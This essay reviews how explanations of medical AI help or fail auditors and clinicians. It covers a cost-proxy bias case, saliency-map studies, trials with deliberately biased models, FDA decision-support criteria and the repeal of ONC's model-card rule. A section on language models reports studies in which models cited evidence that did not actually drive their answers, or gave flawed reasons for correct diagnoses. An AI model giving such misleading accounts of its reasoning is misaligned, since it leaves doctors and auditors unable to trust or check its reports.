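In a 2019 study, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found one of the best-known faults in a medical algorithm without reading any explanations of its scores. American hospitals used the algorithm to decide which patients with complex needs would get extra care, and patients who scored in the top 3% qualified automatically. The researchers obtained the scores, insurance claims and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital.

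Researchers compared Black and white patients with the same score and counted their chronic illnesses. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 on average and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be considerably sicker to qualify. They calculated that if equally sick patients had the same chance of enrolment, the Black share of those enrolled would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%.

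The algorithm did not use race. Its developer used cost as a stand-in for need, so the algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But at the same level of health, Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year, partly because they had less access to care.

A faithful explanation of a patient's score would have listed factors such as earlier hospital bills and prescriptions. These look like reasonable signs of illness, and they did determine the score. The calculation was accurate, so an auditor who checked it step by step would have found nothing wrong. To find the problem, she would have needed data on patients' race and on their health, which the score was supposed to reflect.

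Knowing what the algorithm had been trained to predict also helped the researchers. One line of documentation, "this score estimates next year's costs", would have been more useful for finding the problem than a breakdown of what drove each patient's score. The researchers worked with the developer to train a version that predicted a combination of cost and health. Black patients had more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores, and the new version reduced this excess by 84% in the developer's national data.

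### Heat maps and radiologists' outlines

Most explanations of AI decisions about medical images are heat maps, also called saliency maps. According to *Saliency-Bench*, a benchmark for such maps, researchers evaluate them by whether they highlight the regions that influence the prediction, "aligning the model's rationale with human reasoning". But if a classifier depends on a letter in the corner of an image, a faithful map will highlight that letter rather than the regions a radiologist would use.

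Adriel Saporta and colleagues measured the agreement with radiologists in 2022. They applied seven methods to three types of neural network that looked for ten findings on chest X-rays, such as fluid around the lungs. Radiologists had outlined each finding, and a separate group of radiologists marked the same images to show how well people agree with each other. One of the measures was

overlap = (area in both the map and the outline) / (area in either).

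If the outline and the highlighted region each cover 100 pixels and share 50, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33.

Of the seven saliency-map methods, Grad-CAM did best, but all did significantly worse than the human benchmark. The maps were especially poor at locating small findings and those with complicated shapes. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, a paper on diagnosing glaucoma, describes a similar earlier test by Arun and colleagues. They evaluated eight methods on X-rays of pneumonia and collapsed lungs, and concluded that the use of such maps in medical imaging "warrants additional scrutiny".

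These results count against using the map to show a radiologist where to look. They are harder for an auditor to interpret, because poor overlap could have two causes. The map may not show what the network used, or the network may have used something outside the outline. To tell which, the auditor would need to cover the highlighted region and run the image again. If the diagnosis stays the same, the region probably wasn't essential, although the network may have used it along with other signs of the disease.

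Arun and colleagues also tested faithfulness more directly. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroys what it has learned, and checked whether the map changed. A map that looks the same afterwards can't be describing the trained network. All eight methods failed at least one of their tests.

### Whether validation is enough

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that doctors should not expect explanations to justify decisions about individual patients. Their main example is the heat map. Suppose a classifier reports pneumonia and the map highlights part of the left lung. The classifier might have responded to cloudy tissue, which is a sign of pneumonia, or to the shape of the heart's border or some detail no person would notice. The map shows only the location, so the doctor has to guess which feature mattered, and she is likely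 to assume it was the one she would have looked for.

Like Rudin, they warn that an explanation can be wrong about a particular case without its reader knowing, so a doctor treating a patient has to judge both a prediction and an explanation that may be wrong. They recommend thorough validation on many patients, including patients at other hospitals. Medicine already accepts some drugs that trials have shown to be safe and effective, even though no one fully understands how they work. But they think explanations can help developers and auditors examine a model's behaviour across many cases.

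Sandeep Reddy defended explainable AI in the same journal the following year. Also in 2022, Julia Amann and colleagues gave a more conditional answer, based on software that analyses emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher to a suspected cardiac arrest. In a randomised trial in Copenhagen, dispatchers recognised 93.1% of cardiac arrests with the alerts and 90.5% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. An explanation might persuade dispatchers to act on more of the correct alerts, but they would have to read it while a patient was dying. Amann and colleagues concluded that the value of explanations depends on the setting, the users, the system's role in the decision and how well researchers have validated the system.

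The pneumonia model is a harder case for people who would rely on validation alone, because it would have done well on past patients from any hospital that sent people with asthma to intensive care. A randomised trial of the model in use could have exposed the fault, but only after some patients with asthma had gone home without the care they needed. Reading the graphs was faster and safer. The case still supports Ghassemi and colleagues' distinction, because the graphs described the whole model and the readers were looking for faults in it, not deciding how to treat the next patient.

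### A biased model in front of clinicians

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a model with a known fault. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each participant read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

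Participants judged the first two cases without AI. In the next six, they saw a model's predictions. The researchers randomly assigned them to see these with or without heat maps. Three of the predictions came from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. Depending on the version, the biased model reported pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older, heart failure whenever the patient was obese, or chronic lung disease whenever the X-ray was blurred. In the last case, participants got advice from a fictional colleague.

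Without AI, 73.0% of the participants' diagnoses were correct. The table gives the change from that figure.

| What participants saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

Clinicians got about 27 of every 100 diagnoses wrong on their own, 38 with the biased model, and 36 with the biased model and its heat maps. The maps reduced the error rate by an estimated 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), which is compatible with a modest benefit or none. Even at the favourable end of the interval, clinicians would have made more errors with the biased model and its maps than on their own.

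The biased model's maps showed evidence of the bias, since they highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the diagnosis. But two-thirds of the participants hadn't known that AI models could be systematically biased, so they had no reason to treat a strange map as a warning. An auditor would know that models can be biased. She would also see many cases together and could notice that every patient over 80 got the same diagnosis.

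### Other experiments with clinicians

Explanations added little to accuracy in other studies too. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews about 50 studies and rates only eight as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and finally with a heat map as well. The prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding the heat map raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain, although by then the surgeons were viewing each scan for the third time.

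Tirtha Chanda and colleagues got similar results in 2024 with 116 dermatologists diagnosing melanoma. AI advice raised their average accuracy from about 66% to 72%, and adding explanations in dermatologists' own terms raised it to 73%, again not a significant gain. But the explanations made the dermatologists more confident in their diagnoses and more trusting of the system. The experiment doesn't show whether their confidence would also have risen with a faulty system.

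In 2024, Drew Prinster and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation for AI advice on chest X-rays. Some of the 220 physicians saw a box around the suspicious area, and others saw similar images from earlier patients. When the advice was correct, physicians who saw the box were right 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw similar images. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell to 23.6% with the box and 26.1% with similar images. Physicians who saw the box also decided faster. No group worked without explanations, so the study couldn't measure how much either kind changed accuracy or speed.

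Some studies don't test what happens when the system is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the researchers used only cases in which the advice was correct, so accepting more of it could only improve participants' accuracy.

One way to test whether explanations inform clinicians or only persuade them is to give them a false explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did this in ten cases with software that recommends insulin doses. The doctors were not told that the numbers showing how much each input contributed to the recommendation had been shuffled among the inputs. If doctors become as confident with shuffled reasons as with real ones, the explanation is giving them false assurance. Ten cases are too few to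 measure this well, but the same control would make most of the larger trials more informative.

Newer trials use language models, which give fluent reasons for their advice by default. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors access to ChatGPT's recommendations for six cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for the others. The trial didn't compare advice with and without reasons, so it can't show how much the reasons affected the scores. But the training and the chance to read the reasons didn't prevent the errors from lowering the doctors' scores.

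### Language models' reasons for a diagnosis

In their tests, Mayne and colleagues presented medical cases as short tables of figures, but a doctor who consults a language model usually describes the patient in prose.

In 2025, Katie Matton and colleagues tested AI explanations of answers to medical exam questions. They used a language model to list the facts in each question, such as the patient's age or a particular symptom, and to rewrite the question with one fact changed or removed. They measured how much each change affected the tested model's answers, then checked whether its explanations cited the facts with the largest effects. Some explanations were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer. A doctor might then check the patient's fever because the model had cited it, when the answer depended on something else in the notes.

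A model can also reach the right diagnosis and give wrong reasons. Qiao Jin and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 with vision 207 questions based on medical images. It answered 81.6% correctly, but the rationales for 35.5% of those correct answers contained a mistake, most often in describing the image. For an auditor, this means that a correct answer is not good evidence of a sound argument, or vice versa. The mistakes don't necessarily show that the rationales were unfaithful, because the model may really have relied on a mistaken description. The models in both studies are now old, and the results may not hold for current ones.

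Auditors can test a language model for bias without asking for its reasons. Mahmud Omar and colleagues (2025) presented 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions each, all with the same medical facts. One version gave no social details, and the other 31 described the patient as belonging to different groups. They collected more than 1.7 million answers from nine models. The models recommended scans like CT and MRI significantly more often for patients described as wealthy. The models also recommended a mental health assessment for some groups of gay and transgender patients about six to seven times as often as doctors thought necessary.

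### The FDA's test of independent review

American law gives the makers of some medical software a strong reason to explain its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. But a December 2016 law excludes certain software that supports clinicians' decisions, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance issued in January, describes how the agency applies the exclusion.

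The FDA regulates medical software as a device unless it meets four criteria, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information about a patient or with general medical knowledge, and it must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. The fourth criterion, which concerns explanations, is that the maker must intend the professional to be able to "independently review the basis for such recommendations" and not to rely primarily on them when diagnosing or treating a patient, according to the text in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

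Suppose a program recommends a lower dose of an antibiotic because a patient's kidneys are working poorly, and cites the lab result and the dosing guideline. A doctor can look up both and reach the same conclusion herself. Now suppose another program estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at 82%, and lists heart rate and white blood cell count as the main factors. The doctor can confirm both measurements, but she can't work out from them why the estimate is 82% and not 30%.

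According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating the intended use, patient population and inputs in the software or its labelling, and by describing in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. Most of this information concerns the software as a whole. It would help an auditor more than a list of the factors behind one patient's result, because the auditor could compare the stated population with the hospital's own patients and ask for the validation data.

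The FDA also considers how urgent the decision is and how much of it the software automates, according to the National Law Review. A doctor who has two minutes to respond to a sepsis alert can't review much, however good the explanation is. The FDA is therefore more likely to treat software for such decisions as a device.

The criterion concerns what the maker intends clinicians to be able to do, so a maker can meet it without proving that they do it. Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that many clinicians would not notice a fault even when given an explanation. The software they tested analysed X-rays, so it would not have qualified for the exclusion, but clinicians may have the same difficulty with a list of inputs. An explanation can therefore help to exempt software from the review in which the FDA would have examined evidence that it works. This is reasonable for simple software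 such as the dosing program, because the doctor can check its output herself. It is less reasonable when she can confirm the inputs but not the reasoning.

Boris Babic and colleagues (2021) argued in *Science* that regulators should not require medical AI to be explainable. They thought post-hoc explanations offer only an appearance of understanding, and that regulators should focus on whether a system is safe and effective, using clinical trials if necessary. The FDA doesn't require devices in general to explain their decisions, so makers of software that fails the fourth criterion can still sell it if it meets the rules for devices.

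### Labels for predictive tools in health records

Hospitals also use many predictive tools in their electronic health record software, for example to estimate which patients will soon return to hospital. Since January 2025, a rule from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, has required developers of certified record software to supply information about the predictive tools they provide. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the rule's repeal, counts 31 items, including who developed and funded the tool, its intended use, the data it learned from, its known risks, and how the developer validated it and will monitor it.

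People in the field call this label a model card. In a letter to ONC, the California Attorney General (2026) compared it to a nutrition label and said it can show whether a tool is likely to give biased results, for example because of the patients in its training data. The label doesn't explain individual predictions, but it does have to describe what the tool's output means. That description would have been the most useful part of a label for the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

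ONC is abolishing the requirement through a new rule, HTI-5, which appeared on 28 October 2026. According to the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026), the rule removes the duties to supply the information, to let users see and change it, and to manage the tools' risks. The old requirements remain in the regulations until the rule takes effect on 28 December.

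ONC's main reason for removing the model card requirement is that clinicians rarely opened the cards while caring for patients. It also thinks that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the FDA and a federal rule against discrimination in health care should address the safety of algorithms. The health department expects all of HTI-5, which also removes many requirements unrelated to AI, to save about $1.55 billion.

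Nonalgorithmic reports that most of the public comments opposed the change, and that some pointed out that the label's real readers are the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software. Their work is close to an audit. They need to know before a purchase whether the developer tested the tool on patients like theirs, and afterwards they need a record of what the developer promised. A doctor on a night shift probably doesn't read 31 items about a risk score, but the number of clinicians who click on the label is a poor measure of how useful it is to these staff.

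The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the requirement unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026). Hospitals and clinicians objected that they would now have to vet AI tools themselves, as The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports. ONC may return to the subject in its next proposal, HTI-6, which could appear before the end of 2026.

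In the meantime, a hospital can still demand the same information in its contract with the developer. A large hospital system probably has the bargaining power and staff to do this, but a small rural hospital may have neither. Products will also be harder to compare, because developers will have less reason to use a common format. The Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that ONC assumed in its own analysis that developers will spend their savings on new technology, not on lower prices. Hospitals may therefore pay for the extra vetting without getting a discount.

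A hospital that can't get a good label for a tool can still record what the tool does. Nonalgorithmic gives an example from a pilot called WISeR, in which companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare, a public insurer, will pay for certain treatments. Records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit show that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas. Clinicians then reviewed the rest and approved more than half of them, which raised the approval rate to 84%.

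The AI wasn't necessarily wrong in these 22 cases. It may have been set up to approve only clear cases and pass the doubtful ones to a person. But an auditor can use the figures to decide where to start, without asking the AI for its reasons. She could take a sample of the 22, read the medical files and find out why the clinicians disagreed.
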